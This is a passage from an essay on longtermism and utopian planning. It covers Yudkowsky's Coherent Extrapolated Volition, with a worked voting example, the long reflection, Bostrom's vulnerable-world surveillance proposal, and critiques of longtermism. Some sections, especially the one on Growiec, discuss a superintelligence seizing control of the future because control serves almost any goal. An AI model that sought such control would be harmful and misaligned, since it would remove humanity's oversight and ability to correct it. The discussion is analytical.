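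Thorstad's point weakens the supercluster argument even more. Reaching most of the supercluster would take at least ten million years, or 100,000 centuries. At a risk of one in ten thousand per century, far lower than any longtermist's estimate for this century, the chance of lasting that long is about one in 22,000. For an even chance of lasting that long, the risk would have to average less than one in 140,000 per century.

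Longtermists who accept the large numbers therefore have to believe that we live in an unusually dangerous period, and that the risk will later fall almost to nothing and stay there. They have some grounds for this. A disaster on one planet would not kill people on a thousand others, and a superintelligence might prevent engineered plagues and wars better than any government has. But a hostile machine or a war could spread to the other planets too. The appendix to Bostrom's 2002 paper adds another danger, that competition among our descendants would gradually eliminate everything they do for its own sake. He thought the only way to prevent this might be a "singleton", a single agent at the highest level of organisation, such as a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence. Either would have to keep working for millions of years, and somebody would have to decide at the start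 what it should protect.

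## Early plans to let humanity decide for itself, 2004 to 2020

If one superintelligence guarded civilisation for millions of years, its programmers would have extraordinary power over everyone who came later. Several writers who hoped for a cosmic future saw this danger early and looked for ways to keep the programmers from imposing their own opinions.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) ridiculed designers who would give a machine "Four Great Moral Principles" without asking what would happen if they had picked the wrong four. A machine designed only to keep people safe might take away their liberty to protect them from pain. He called programmers, including himself, "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no larger vote than anyone else. He also thought arguments about life after superintelligence distracted people from the harder technical work, so he announced that members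 of his mailing list would have to donate $10 for every 48 hours they spent arguing about what his plan would produce.

### How extrapolation works

Yudkowsky starts from the difference between what people choose and what they want. In his example, Fred hopes to find a diamond and may take one of two boxes. He chooses box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B, because he would have chosen it had he known where the diamond was. The plan is for a superintelligence to work out humanity's volition on much harder matters, including what a superintelligence should do.

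The machine would begin with everyone then alive and model each mind in as much detail as it needed. It would then predict what these people would want after four changes. They would know more, as Fred would if someone opened the boxes for him. They would think faster and better, and so notice solutions they now miss. They would be more like the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred has decided to kill Steve because, he says, Steve is a danger to others. The machine finds that Fred is acting out of hatred, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he would be horrified by his plan if the hatred faded. It would not count killing Steve as something Fred wants. Lastly, people would have "grown up farther together", so the machine would have to predict how they would influence one another, rather than what each would conclude alone.

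The results may be unclear. Yudkowsky uses "spread" for wishes that the machine cannot predict because a person might develop in many directions, and "muddle" for wishes that contradict themselves, as when someone would complain whether or not he got a banana. He uses "distance" for how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as he is now. If the distance is short, Fred would agree as soon as he heard the reason, but if it is long, he would be unable to understand his own wish.

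Wishes cohere when many people's clear wishes agree strongly and few people strongly disagree. Unlike in a majority vote, a weak and muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a firm one held by 10%. The machine needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if our distant future selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons we cannot follow, that is a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake we have, but a poor reason to fill our lives with it now.

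Where people's wishes depend on choices they have yet to make, the machine should keep their options open and wait. If their wishes as a whole are too chaotic, it should call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess. Yudkowsky accepts that humanity may not want anything coherent.

### An example with three groups

Yudkowsky gives no formula for coherence, so this example is only an illustration. Suppose humanity consists of settlers, who want to spread to other stars; stewards, who want the Earth and the human body to stay much as they are; and bliss-seekers, who want every mind to feel constant joy. Many stewards at first oppose a cure for ageing because they think it would overcrowd the Earth, but change their minds when they learn it would not. Some settlers want to leave mainly because they hate the stewards, but they wish they didn't hate them, so the machine discounts that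 motive.

The machine then rates each group's idealised wish from −1 (firmly against) to +1 (firmly in favour), with muddled wishes rated closer to zero. It multiplies each rating by the group's share of the population and adds them up. Suppose it needs a total of 0.5 to take an action itself but only 0.2 to stop other people from taking one.

| Proposal | Settlers (50%) | Stewards (30%) | Bliss-seekers (20%) | Total |
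|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer everyone a cure for ageing | +0.8 | +0.6 | +0.9 | 0.76 |
| Send ships to other stars | +0.6 | −0.8 | +0.1 | 0.08 |
| Stop people from rewiring unwilling minds | +0.7 | +1.0 | −0.4 | 0.57 |

The machine offers the cure and protects the unwilling. A simple vote would also send the ships, with 70% in favour, but the machine does not send them, because the stewards' strong opposition nearly cancels the settlers' enthusiasm. It does not stop the ships either, because the total for stopping them is −0.08. When wishes fail to cohere, this arrangement favours people who can act on their own. Here the settlers get their way, because they can build ships without help and the stewards cannot prevent them.

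Yudkowsky himself worries about a worse case, in which 80% of humanity remain selfish even after idealisation and choose to exclude the other 20% from all later decisions. If the settlers and stewards wanted to exclude the bliss-seekers with a strength of 0.9, and the bliss-seekers opposed this as firmly as possible, the total would be

0.8 × 0.9 − 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.52,

and the machine would exclude them. The paper does say at first that blocking agreement should be easier than creating it. If opposition counted double, the total would fall to 0.32 and the bliss-seekers would keep their say. But two days after writing this rule, Yudkowsky decided that it might not belong in the machine's starting program. He feared that it would make the programmers' mistakes too hard to undo, and he wanted a large enough majority to be able to rewrite the whole system. A majority with that power can correct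 the programmers, but it can also disenfranchise a minority.

Yudkowsky considered writing a bill of rights into the machine but decided against it, because he thought he would get at least three out of ten rights wrong. He suggested that a "Last Judge" might look at the predicted outcome and approve or reject it, without being able to change anything else. But he worried that a judge from our own time might reject a good future because of its improvements. An American of 1800 who was shown the year 2000 might have vetoed it out of horror at interracial marriage, and Yudkowsky thought any really good future would contain something that would horrify us too.

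The machine's first program is also meant to be temporary. Once it has found what humanity wants, it may replace itself with a constitution, a different machine or nothing at all. Yudkowsky hoped it would give humanity time to grow up, and that people would decide more by direct vote as they became wiser.

### Objections to extrapolation

Some objections concern who gets a say. Neither animals nor future people get one at the start, though Yudkowsky expected there might be octillions of future people. He leaves the question of whether to admit chimpanzees to the first round. A pig's interests would therefore count only as far as humans, many of whom eat pork, would come to care about pigs. Defenders can reply that people who knew more about pigs would care more about them, and that somebody has to make the first decision about who is included.

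Infants complicate this because a six-month-old's mind may contain no wish to become an adult human, so extrapolating it in isolation might produce something very strange. Yudkowsky would let the adult majority decide what counts as helping the child. The problem of infants is one of his two reasons for not simply granting each person their own extrapolated wish. The other is that a collective system allows a later switch to an individual one, while a system of separate individual wishes would leave people no way to agree on changing its rules. Extrapolation might therefore lead to Nozick's framework, with its freedom to leave, but does not guarantee it.

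Another objection is that people's wishes may not converge. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists this as one of the plan's two main problems, along with the great difficulty of building such a machine. Yudkowsky answers that many disagreements rest on mistakes of fact or on feelings people would rather not have. He adds that hatreds cancel out because each side hates the other, while the goodwill of people like Gandhi and Martin Luther King adds up because it extends to everyone.

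*The Long (Self-)Correction*, a later post, argues that people's conclusions depend on the order in which they encounter ideas. Even with perfect memory, someone who reads Western philosophy before Eastern philosophy will understand both differently from someone who reads them in the opposite order. The machine could therefore find strong agreement that would not have emerged if it had taught everyone the same facts in a different order. It could guard against this by trying many orders and treating only the shared results as coherent. That fits Yudkowsky's wish for "emergency first aid" rather than a complete plan for the future, but it may leave very little beyond preventing disasters that nearly everyone already wants to prevent.

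Berlin raised a political objection to this kind of idea in 1958, when he warned of rulers who claim to know what a person's "real" self wants and then coerce the actual person in its name. Yudkowsky saw this danger. He says that between human beings, if someone has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles the matter. He relaxes this rule for the machine because it would predict better than humans do and would lack their evolved taste for meddling. In June 2004 he also told a mailing list that starting the machine would itself be an act of extrapolated humanity, so the collective volition would not be something external that an independent machine tried to satisfy. But a patient who would agree to an operation if he knew more has still not agreed to it, and a surgeon who went ahead would need some further justification.

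Choosing this procedure over others is itself a moral choice, because it gives everyone equal weight, counts only living humans, and trusts reflection over scripture or tradition. Tarleton (2010), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, prefers the procedure because any particular moral theory would face serious objections, but the procedure faces some of them too. Yudkowsky concedes that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." He defends his choice by imagining that members of al-Qaeda are building a superintelligence and sincerely fear making a mistake. They ask what advice they would give to an atheist American Jew doing the same work. They cannot tell him to follow the Qur'an, since he wouldn't, so they tell him to distrust his present opinions and include the whole world, which is the advice Yudkowsky follows himself.

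The thought experiment shows that bitter enemies could accept the same procedure if each thought he might be wrong. It gives no reason to accept the procedure to people who are sure they are right, who are also the most likely to impose a vision. Still, it suggests that anyone planning the future on others' behalf should ask whether they would be content for their opponents to use the same method.

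### Fun Theory

Yudkowsky eventually described what a good future might contain, in a series of blog posts called Fun Theory written around the turn of 2009. He took up George Orwell's complaint that writers of utopias describe places where hardly anyone would want to live. A heaven of rest appeals to an exhausted farm worker, but after a few weeks he would want something to do.

The posts argue that people need challenges that use their abilities and keep changing. Yudkowsky discusses a Greg Egan novel in which an immortal reprogrammes himself to love carving table legs and contentedly fills a warehouse with them. Most readers find this horrible, which Yudkowsky explains by saying that the carver learns nothing new. He also criticises Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which humans live pleasantly alongside far more capable machines, because the humans no longer matter much to the course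 of events. He would prefer a superintelligence that improves the basic conditions of life but leaves people to solve their own problems.

Yudkowsky uses these examples to argue that human values are complicated and that omitting just one can ruin a future. A machine that had every human value except our dislike of boredom might find the single best experience and repeat it forever. This is a good argument against designing a utopia around pleasure alone, but it is less secure as a description of what a utopia should contain, because a monk who has spent decades learning to want less might not see the need for an endless supply of harder challenges. Yudkowsky did not intend the posts as a program for a machine. They work better as a list of ways to fail, which people may be able to agree on even if they want very different lives.

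### Bostrom's alternatives

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) treats extrapolated volition as one example of "indirect normativity". In this approach, designers tell the machine how to find out what is valuable and rely on its superior intelligence to do so, instead of specifying the values themselves. Bostrom's main reason is that our moral beliefs may be as badly mistaken as those of every earlier age.

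He considers two alternatives that refer to morality itself. Under "moral rightness", the machine would do whatever is morally right, whether or not any human knows what that is. This avoids having to decide whose wishes count and how to idealise them. But there may be no moral facts, and if there are, we may not like what they require. If pleasure is the only good and everyone ought to produce as much of it as possible, the machine might kill us all and turn every available galaxy into whatever arrangement of matter feels the most pleasure.

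Under "moral permissibility", the machine would do whatever humanity's extrapolated volition preferred among the actions that are not morally wrong. This leaves people a real choice if morality permits many futures, but if it demands the best possible outcome, the two proposals give the same result. Bostrom suggests that humanity might keep the Milky Way for itself and let the rest of the accessible universe become pure pleasure. That would give up only a tiny fraction of the possible pleasure, but a strict moral theory would still forbid it.

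Bostrom also proposes a "common good principle", under which people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. A company could apply it by promising to distribute any profits above some enormous sum to everyone on Earth. Companies would find this promise easiest to make early, before they knew which of them would succeed. But the principle leaves open who decides what counts as a benefit, so a company could share its profits with everyone and still choose the superintelligence's goals alone.

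### The long reflection

In 2018 interviews collected in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), MacAskill said that AI systems should offer arguments on moral questions, and perhaps new experiences, while people kept the final judgement or handed it over very gradually. In one interview he imagined people building obedient AI systems and telling them to work out what is right and then do it. He called this reckless, though he was sympathetic to the view that there are moral facts.

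MacAskill called this period the long reflection. Humanity would first reduce the risk of extinction almost to zero. Then perhaps ten billion people would spend 10,000 years working out what is valuable before they settled the stars or committed to one kind of civilisation. By Bostrom's formula for delay, waiting that long is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a good future by one in a hundred thousand. MacAskill illustrated the need to reflect with Aristotle, who was brilliant and morally serious but still defended slavery. If people never found the answer, they could compromise by devoting part of the universe to art and ordinary human flourishing and other parts to pure bliss. MacAskill also considered giving everyone an equal share of the galaxies and letting them trade, though he worried that many people would then miss the right answer.

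The philosopher Toby Ord made the idea part of a strategy for humanity in *The Precipice* (2020). In the passage reprinted in *The Long Reflection* (Ord 2020), he observes that persecution has declined over the centuries but that moral progress is unfinished, citing the billions of animals in the modern meat industry. He argues that humanity should first reach "existential security", then undertake the long reflection, and only then try to achieve its potential.

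*What is existential security*, a forum post on the book, notes that existential security means existential risk is low and stays low, since small risks add up over long periods. To have a 95% chance of surviving a reflection of 10,000 years, humanity would have to keep the risk below about one in 195,000 per year. Ord puts this century's risk at one in six, or about one in 550 per year if it is spread evenly. He is therefore asking for a world at least 350 times safer than ours before the reflection starts. Humanity could accept a higher annual risk if the reflection took only a few centuries, which Ord thinks might be enough.

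Some longtermists had told people who care most about preventing suffering to help humanity survive first, because wiser descendants could always decide not to colonise space if that would cause too much suffering. The ethicist Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA quotes, objected that a future run by careful, modest altruists is the one that least needs help. Most of the suffering he feared would come from futures in which events pass a point of no return before such people gain control. His objection doesn't rule out a long reflection, but it is a reason not to rely on one to put right whatever we neglect now.

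### The power to hold change back

Critics of the long reflection doubt that anyone could sustain it without enormous power. Hanson (2021), in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, points out that most irreversible change happens without any single irreversible decision. Millions of people make small, connected choices, and within a few decades nobody can reverse the result without great harm. No government decided that most of humanity should live in cities, for instance, but sending everyone back to the land would now be a catastrophe. Preventing this kind of change for centuries would take far more control over ordinary life than preventing nuclear war. Hanson thinks it would require something that deserves to be called a world government.

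He adds that this government might never step down. People would grow up in a static society devoted to debating values, and many would come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it indefinitely. The long reflection would then cause the lock-in it was meant to prevent, in which values or institutions become fixed for a very long time.

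Ord, whom Hanson quotes at length, asks for less than this. He wants humanity to be confident of "the broad shape" of its goal before it takes any bold step that it might be unable to undo, such as changing human biology. He also warns that a world state could lock in bad values, and guesses that a bare minimum of binding international rules would be enough. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, a critique of MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, describes a stricter plan under which mankind makes no irreversible decisions. Hanson's objection is very strong against the stricter plan. Ord's version would need much less coercion, but it would allow the slow drift that Hanson describes, and after a thousand years people might find that they had settled many of the questions by accident.

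Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, argues that the phases are in the wrong order. Abolishing the risk of nuclear war might take a world government, or a single power with a monopoly on the weapons. Good moral thinking might require enhancing human intelligence. Both are the kind of momentous choice that the long reflection is supposed to examine, but people would have to make them before it began. If they chose badly, the philosophers might be unable or unwilling to reverse those choices. Aristotle defended slavery, which his own society relied on, and Stocker expects philosophers in the long reflection to defend their society's institutions too.

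Stocker also doubts that people would wait. Whoever reached the galaxy first might gain so much that it would be rational to leave early, and the more likely others are to leave, the less sense it makes to stay. He concludes that nobody could expect the reflection to finish. That is too strong, because it assumes that leaving early is hard to prevent or punish. But even rare departures add up. If a thousand groups could each launch a ship, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so each year, the chance that none would leave would be about 37% over a thousand years and almost nil over 10,000. Reliable prevention would require an authority that could watch and overrule every group, and Stocker expects such an authority to be authoritarian.

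The burden would also fall on the people living under it. Over ten thousand years, about 500 generations would each give up new technologies for the sake of people they would never meet. Like Berlin, Stocker quotes Herzen's objection to treating the living as supports for a floor on which others will one day dance.

Stocker thinks the best reply to his argument is that computers might make the reflection short. By one estimate, all human thought so far has taken 10³⁶ operations, and a computer the size of a planet might perform 10⁴² every second. It could repeat all that thought in a millionth of a second, so a few days might be enough for moral philosophy. A reflection that short would not need a world government to protect it. But people would first have to build the computer, with all the risks that involves, and they would be trusting a machine's conclusions in much the way that MacAskill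 called reckless. The computer would also help only if moral philosophy is a kind of calculation with an answer, and Stocker follows Berlin in thinking that it may not be. Athens and Sparta both achieved real goods, and more time to think would not have made it possible to combine those goods in one city.

MacAskill himself wrote in 2022 that a long reflection was unlikely to happen and was better treated as an ideal to approximate. His later idea of viatopia generalises the long reflection.

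### Growiec on what a superintelligence should want

The economist Jakub Growiec returned to extrapolated volition in a January 2026 essay, when companies were openly trying to build superintelligence. He expects a superintelligence to take control whatever its final goal is, because control helps with almost any goal. The only good outcome he sees is that it then pursues humanity's coherent extrapolated volition.

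Growiec thinks that this volition exists but that we can never fully know it, partly because we do not know what future technology will make possible. In his view, no religion or philosophy captures it, and the doctrines that did most harm were those that valued consistency over correcting their own mistakes. But he thinks human behaviour gives some clues. People everywhere try to gain control over their surroundings by staying alive, gathering resources, using them efficiently and looking for better methods. He infers that humanity as a whole wants to control as much of the universe's matter and energy as it can, to overcome illness, ageing and death, and to understand the world. These aims make up much of the cosmic utopian programme, although he does not describe an ideal society.

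The inference is shaky, as Growiec partly admits. Someone who saves money may want to buy a yacht or found a hospital, and we can't tell which from the saving alone. Likewise, a drive for control is compatible with almost any final goal. Yudkowsky's procedure also sets aside desires that people wish they did not have, and many people may wish they did not want to control everything around them. The stewards in the earlier example want to live on one planet and have no interest in the rest.

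Growiec gives a reason to worry about who would be included. Over the centuries people have extended their concern from the family to the nation and then to all humanity, but the greatest advances came when economies needed skilled human workers. If machines do that work, that concern may narrow again. He objects more firmly to plans to let machines replace us. Since humanity's volition comes from individual people who want control over their own lives, he argues, it must always include human survival and human control over the future.

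This leads Growiec to suspect that humanity's volition includes a refusal to hand over control, in which case even a peaceful takeover by a kind machine would be dystopian. Yudkowsky had allowed for this. If people's extrapolated wishes were against having a machine act on them, his machine would replace itself with something they did want or shut itself down. But shutting down would leave other developers free to build a machine without that safeguard. Growiec thinks it would be in humanity's interest to develop AI only while it remains an obedient tool, and to go further only with proof that its goals match ours. He expects this to fail, because nobody knows where the dangerous thresholds lie and we would find out only after crossing them.

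## The charge that grand ends excuse harm and bypass consent, since 2019

Popper and Berlin worried about what people might do for the sake of a perfect society. Critics have since raised the same worry about longtermists, who imagine a future far larger than anything Lenin promised. Émile Torres, a philosopher who defended longtermist ideas in a book before turning against them, has pressed the charge hardest. In *Against longtermism*, a 2021 essay for the magazine Aeon, Torres called longtermism "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today".

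### From astronomical value to violence

Torres gave more of the reasoning in another essay, *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021), in the magazine Current Affairs, writing that longtermism contains "all the ingredients necessary for a genocidal catastrophe". Peter Singer, a utilitarian philosopher whose work on poverty helped to inspire the effective altruism movement, gave a milder warning in a newspaper column in October 2021. He thought people who judge everything by its effect on humanity's survival will come to see today's problems as trivial, and may excuse almost any act that improves our chances of spreading beyond the Earth. He did not accuse any living longtermist of wanting atrocities, but noted that Marx had not wanted them either.

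Neither writer sets the argument out in steps, but it comes to this:

1. The future could contain astronomically many good lives.
2. A good life that never begins is as great a loss as one cut short.
3. People should do whatever has the highest expected value (the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability), whoever gets hurt.
4. So a tiny increase in the chance of reaching that future outweighs any harm to people alive now.
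5. Sooner or later, somebody with power will believe that a terrible act would bring about such an increase.
6. That person will conclude that he ought to do it.

The fourth step follows from the first three by arithmetic. The Oxford philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill calculated in 2021 that if 10¹⁴ people are still to live, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point is worth as much as saving a million lives:

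10¹⁴ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁶.

In the Current Affairs essay, Torres imagines them in front of two buttons. One would save a million living people, and the other would change the odds by that minute amount. Torres says that, by their reasoning, they would have to toss a coin to choose.

Most people find this absurd, but both buttons save lives. To justify genocide, we would need a button that kills 900,000 people and improves the odds by the same amount, together with a theory that requires pressing it. Plenty of people think a donor may choose between two charities by counting lives, but deny that a surgeon may kill one patient to save five others with his organs. Greaves and MacAskill's calculation concerns the donor's kind of choice. It supports killing only if we add the third premise, that nothing matters except the expected total.

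Donors can still do serious harm by neglecting people. Torres quotes a 2013 doctoral thesis by the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who later helped direct tens of millions of dollars in grants. Beckstead wrote that saving a life in a rich country now seemed to him substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because people in rich countries innovate more and so benefit later generations more. *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that other things are not equal, since a donation goes much further in a poor country. It adds that Beckstead was giving thousands of dollars to fight global poverty while living on about $20,000 a year as a student. He clearly didn't despise the poor. But his reasoning ranks living people by their usefulness to future generations, and a donor who shared his theory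 but made different estimates might stop helping the poor altogether.

According to the same post, Torres cuts quotations short. Torres quotes Bostrom as saying that our first four priorities should all be to reduce existential risk, but leaves out the opening words, "For standard utilitarians". Bostrom did call the collapse of civilisation "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind", but in the next sentence he suggested that perhaps we should regard both collapse and extinction as unimaginably bad. The post also says he isn't even a consequentialist, meaning someone who judges acts only by their results. These corrections matter more for judging Bostrom than for judging the argument, because the missing words will not hold back a reader who is a standard utilitarian.

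### What the historical comparisons can show

In Farsight's *Treacherous Utopia*, which interviews a critic and a supporter of longtermism, Torres compares longtermism with earlier movements that promised paradise. Hitler offered Germans a thousand-year Reich, an idea with roots in Christian beliefs about the end of the world. The Taiping Heavenly Kingdom, a Christian-inspired movement in nineteenth-century China, started a war against the Qing dynasty that killed more than 30 million people, by Torres's figure. Singer's column made a similar comparison with the Soviet Union.

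These cases show that people who expect a paradise have sometimes killed on a huge scale, and that a founder's good intentions are no safeguard. We cannot tell from them how often this happens, because we would also have to count the utopians who harmed no one, such as the Shakers, who lived in celibate communes, and the mass killers who expected no paradise, such as the Mongol conquerors. The Nazi comparison is also weaker than the Soviet one. Stalin's officials could describe a famine as necessary to build a society that would one day be good for everyone, whereas murder was part of the Nazis' goal, because they wanted a world without Jews.

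Anders Sandberg, a futurist who worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, told Farsight that any ideology can do harm. Religions have led to wars and the search for justice led to the Gulag, but nobody concludes we should give up justice. This is true, but it would excuse any ideology, so we still need to ask why some believers turn violent. A believer seems most dangerous when he thinks the prize is enormous, time is short and particular people stand in the way. Longtermists who think this century will decide everything already hold the first two beliefs.

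Torres's main present-day example is Yudkowsky, who wrote in Time magazine in 2023 that governments should stop the training of the most powerful AI systems and be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the rules, even at some risk of nuclear war. Torres explains the reasoning as being that a nuclear war might kill five billion people and leave three billion to rebuild and perhaps create utopia, whereas hostile AI would leave no one.

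But this calculation works without any utopia. Suppose that the threat of bombing lowers the chance that AI kills all eight billion people by x, and raises the chance of a nuclear war by y. On average, it saves people who are already alive if

8x > 5y.

Yudkowsky's conclusion is alarming mainly because he is so sure that AI will kill everyone. Someone who shared his fear could agree with him even if they cared nothing for future generations. Counting future lives would make a difference if x were very small. A person who counted 10¹⁴ of them would accept the risk of war even if x were only a ten-thousandth of y, and would hardly need to check whether the danger from AI was real. Sandberg says he has never met a longtermist who condones violence. Whether Yudkowsky is a counterexample depends partly on how we regard governments that use force to uphold a treaty.

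### Limits on the means

MacAskill rejects the third premise. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), his book-length case for longtermism, he says that concern for the long term does not justify violating people's rights. He argues that people who calculate that a harmful act will do more good than harm are nearly always wrong. He also finds it plausible that harming people is wrong even when it would bring about the best outcome, and argues that anyone unsure which moral theory is correct should take that possibility seriously.

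How much protection moral uncertainty provides depends on how we handle it. One popular method is to multiply the value that each theory gives an act by our confidence in that theory, and then add up the results. Suppose someone has only 1% confidence in total utilitarianism and 99% in a theory on which killing a million people is as bad as losing a billion lives. If the killing would on average save 10¹⁵ future lives, the sum is

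0.01 × 10¹⁵ − 0.99 × 10⁹ ≈ 10¹³,

and the massacre comes out as right. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, note that methods of this kind tend to let total utilitarianism outweigh its rivals once we assume a large future population. A ban on killing therefore has to work as a veto, rather than as one more number in the sum. Sandberg recommends hedging our moral bets by dividing our efforts between the things that might matter. That is good advice for a charity with a budget, but nobody can hedge by committing half an atrocity.

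An absolute veto would forbid us even to kill one guard to stop him from releasing a plague that would kill everyone. Most people would make an exception there. But if vast stakes justify exceptions, and the future always has vast stakes, the veto has no practical force. We could avoid this by allowing exceptions only to protect people who exist or will exist anyway, never to bring more people into existence. This distinction fits how most of us think about emergencies, though total utilitarians deny that it matters.

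The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022 raised these questions within the longtermist movement. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was convicted of fraud in 2023. In a March 2026 lecture in Public Seminar, the philosopher Alice Crary recalls that MacAskill had encouraged Bankman-Fried to earn money in order to give it away and had advised FTX's charitable fund. Earlier in 2022, the economist Tyler Cowen had asked Bankman-Fried whether he would accept a gamble with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying this one, and whether he would keep playing. Bankman-Fried said yes, with some caveats.

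Each round of the gamble has a 51% chance of doubling the number of Earths and otherwise kills everyone. This multiplies the expected number of Earths by 2 × 0.51, or 1.02, so someone who maximises expected value should never stop. After ten rounds, the average is about 1.2 Earths, but the chance that anybody is still alive is 0.51¹⁰, or about one in 840. The gamble only copies the world we have, which suggests that the fault lies more in maximising without limits than in hoping for a utopia. But this doesn't clear utopian aims of blame, since Popper's planners silenced their opponents to protect a blueprint, without any such calculation. We also can't tell whether Bankman-Fried's philosophy caused his fraud, because greed would explain it just as well.

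### Bostrom's case for surveillance

Critics often point to Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* as proof that longtermists would accept tyranny. In it, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that, by default, destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anybody could have made a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Nobody knew beforehand that making one would be hard, so he thinks we were lucky that it was.

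Nick Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless we leave what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing terrible crimes, and the world cannot reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People also have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half the world's economic output for over a decade.

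Bostrom considers several responses, including giving up research, keeping discoveries secret and changing people's motives, but finds no general solution among them. Halving the number of people who want to destroy civilisation might reduce the danger from weapons that anyone could use by only 5 or 10%, because a few attackers might be enough. He concludes that a general solution would need policing that could stop almost anyone preparing an attack, and global governance strong enough to restrain states.

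He illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record in all directions. AI monitors the recordings and alerts a "freedom officer" if it detects something suspicious. The officer can then question the wearer or send a drone. The system blurs intimate body parts, and AI and human supervisors watch the officers.

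Bostrom says that the truth of the vulnerable world hypothesis is an open question, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. If it is true, he argues, that is a reason for surveillance and global governance. He does not recommend that we build them, or say whether this reason outweighs the objections. He names several, including that despots could use surveillance to prevent rebellion, that an intolerant majority could impose its way of life on everyone, and that a bad world government might never allow a better system to replace it. He suggests starting with smaller steps, such as monitoring certain biology laboratories.

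Cremer and Kemp overstate Bostrom's position when they call extreme policing and surveillance his "preferred solution". A commenter on the forum post *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* also defends him, saying that critics frequently misread him on this. But his own writing gives the criticism some basis. In his summary for policymakers, he says that a general defence against weapons of this kind would need worldwide surveillance in real time, in some cases before anyone had invented the weapon. He discusses building the system early and leaving it on standby, which he admits would risk "turnkey totalitarianism", and he thinks the risk might be worth taking. He also says that, as far as his hypothesis is concerned, one dominant superpower could impose the protection on everyone else.

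The case for surveillance does not rest on astronomical numbers, though. Bostrom deliberately set the threshold for devastation well below extinction, so that people who care only about the present would have a reason to listen. Longtermists actually have more reason than most to refuse. Let v be the chance that surveillance prevents a devastating attack, and t the chance that it creates a permanent world tyranny. If the attack would be as bad as D and the tyranny as bad as L, then surveillance is worthwhile only if

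vD > tL.

An attack that killed 15% of humanity would not be an existential catastrophe, because humanity could recover, but a permanent tyranny would be. A longtermist who thinks the tyranny would be a million times worse should support surveillance only if it is more than a million times likelier to stop such an attack than to create the tyranny. The astronomical numbers are a reason for surveillance only against attacks that might themselves cause extinction or permanent ruin.

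Others complain that Bostrom's remedy requires too much control by any measure. Responding to an earlier version, Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that the world is becoming more vulnerable and warned against relying too heavily on governance. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a later forum post, argues that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would attack regardless of the consequences, which would mean over 8,000 attackers worldwide. At one in a billion, there would be eight. Eight people with homemade nuclear bombs could do terrible harm without ending civilisation, and a world of freedom tags would be a very great sacrifice to stop them. But if a plague that could kill billions were easy to make, even one attacker would be too many.

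### Deudney on the dangers of space

Bostrom's urn contains technologies that humanity might regret. The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that space travel is already one of them. Long-range nuclear missiles fly through space and cut the time needed to destroy a distant city to about half an hour. Deudney thinks enthusiasts leave this out when they describe the space age as a story of exploration.

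He expects settlement to make matters worse. Engineers who could push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it, and a large asteroid would do more damage than any nuclear weapon. Colonists on Mars would have their own interests, and over time might become a different species with little sympathy for ours. A government that controlled its citizens' air would find it easy to oppress them. He would pursue arms control and keep satellites that serve people on Earth, but would not start colonies.

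Deudney's argument challenges the longtermist claim that settling space makes humanity safer. Distant settlements would protect us against accidents and local plagues, but each new one is also another possible enemy. Ten settlements make 45 possible pairs of opponents. A longtermist can reply that distance would eventually protect people, because hardly anyone could attack a settlement several light years away. But humanity would first have to survive a period when its colonies were close enough to attack one another. By Bostrom's formula for delay, waiting a few thousand years before starting would lose almost none of the future's value. Deudney's argument therefore gives longtermists a strong reason to wait, though not necessarily a reason to stay on Earth forever.

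### Who decides what counts as a catastrophe

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp objected to the way a small group was making such decisions on everyone's behalf. They knew the field from inside, since Cremer was at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and Kemp at a similar centre in Cambridge. They use the term "techno-utopian approach" for the ideas on which scholars founded the study of existential risk. It has three commitments:

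- **Transhumanism:** posthuman ways of living could be far more valuable than ours, and we should explore them.
- **Total utilitarianism:** the largest sum of well-being is best, as in *Astronomical Waste*.
- **Strong longtermism:** in some situations, we ought to choose whatever we expect to be best for the long-run future.

Together they imply an overwhelming duty to reach a technologically advanced future full of happy beings, by exceptional means if necessary. Cremer and Kemp admit that writers differ and that few endorse every part of this, but they think the best-known works share the same broad vision.

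Cremer and Kemp argue that very few people share the utopian vision. In one survey, less than a quarter of philosophers identified as consequentialists, and total utilitarians are only a fraction of those. A 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association found that 90% of respondents were men. Cremer and Kemp also expect many people to reject Bostrom's view that permanent stagnation belongs in the same category as extinction.

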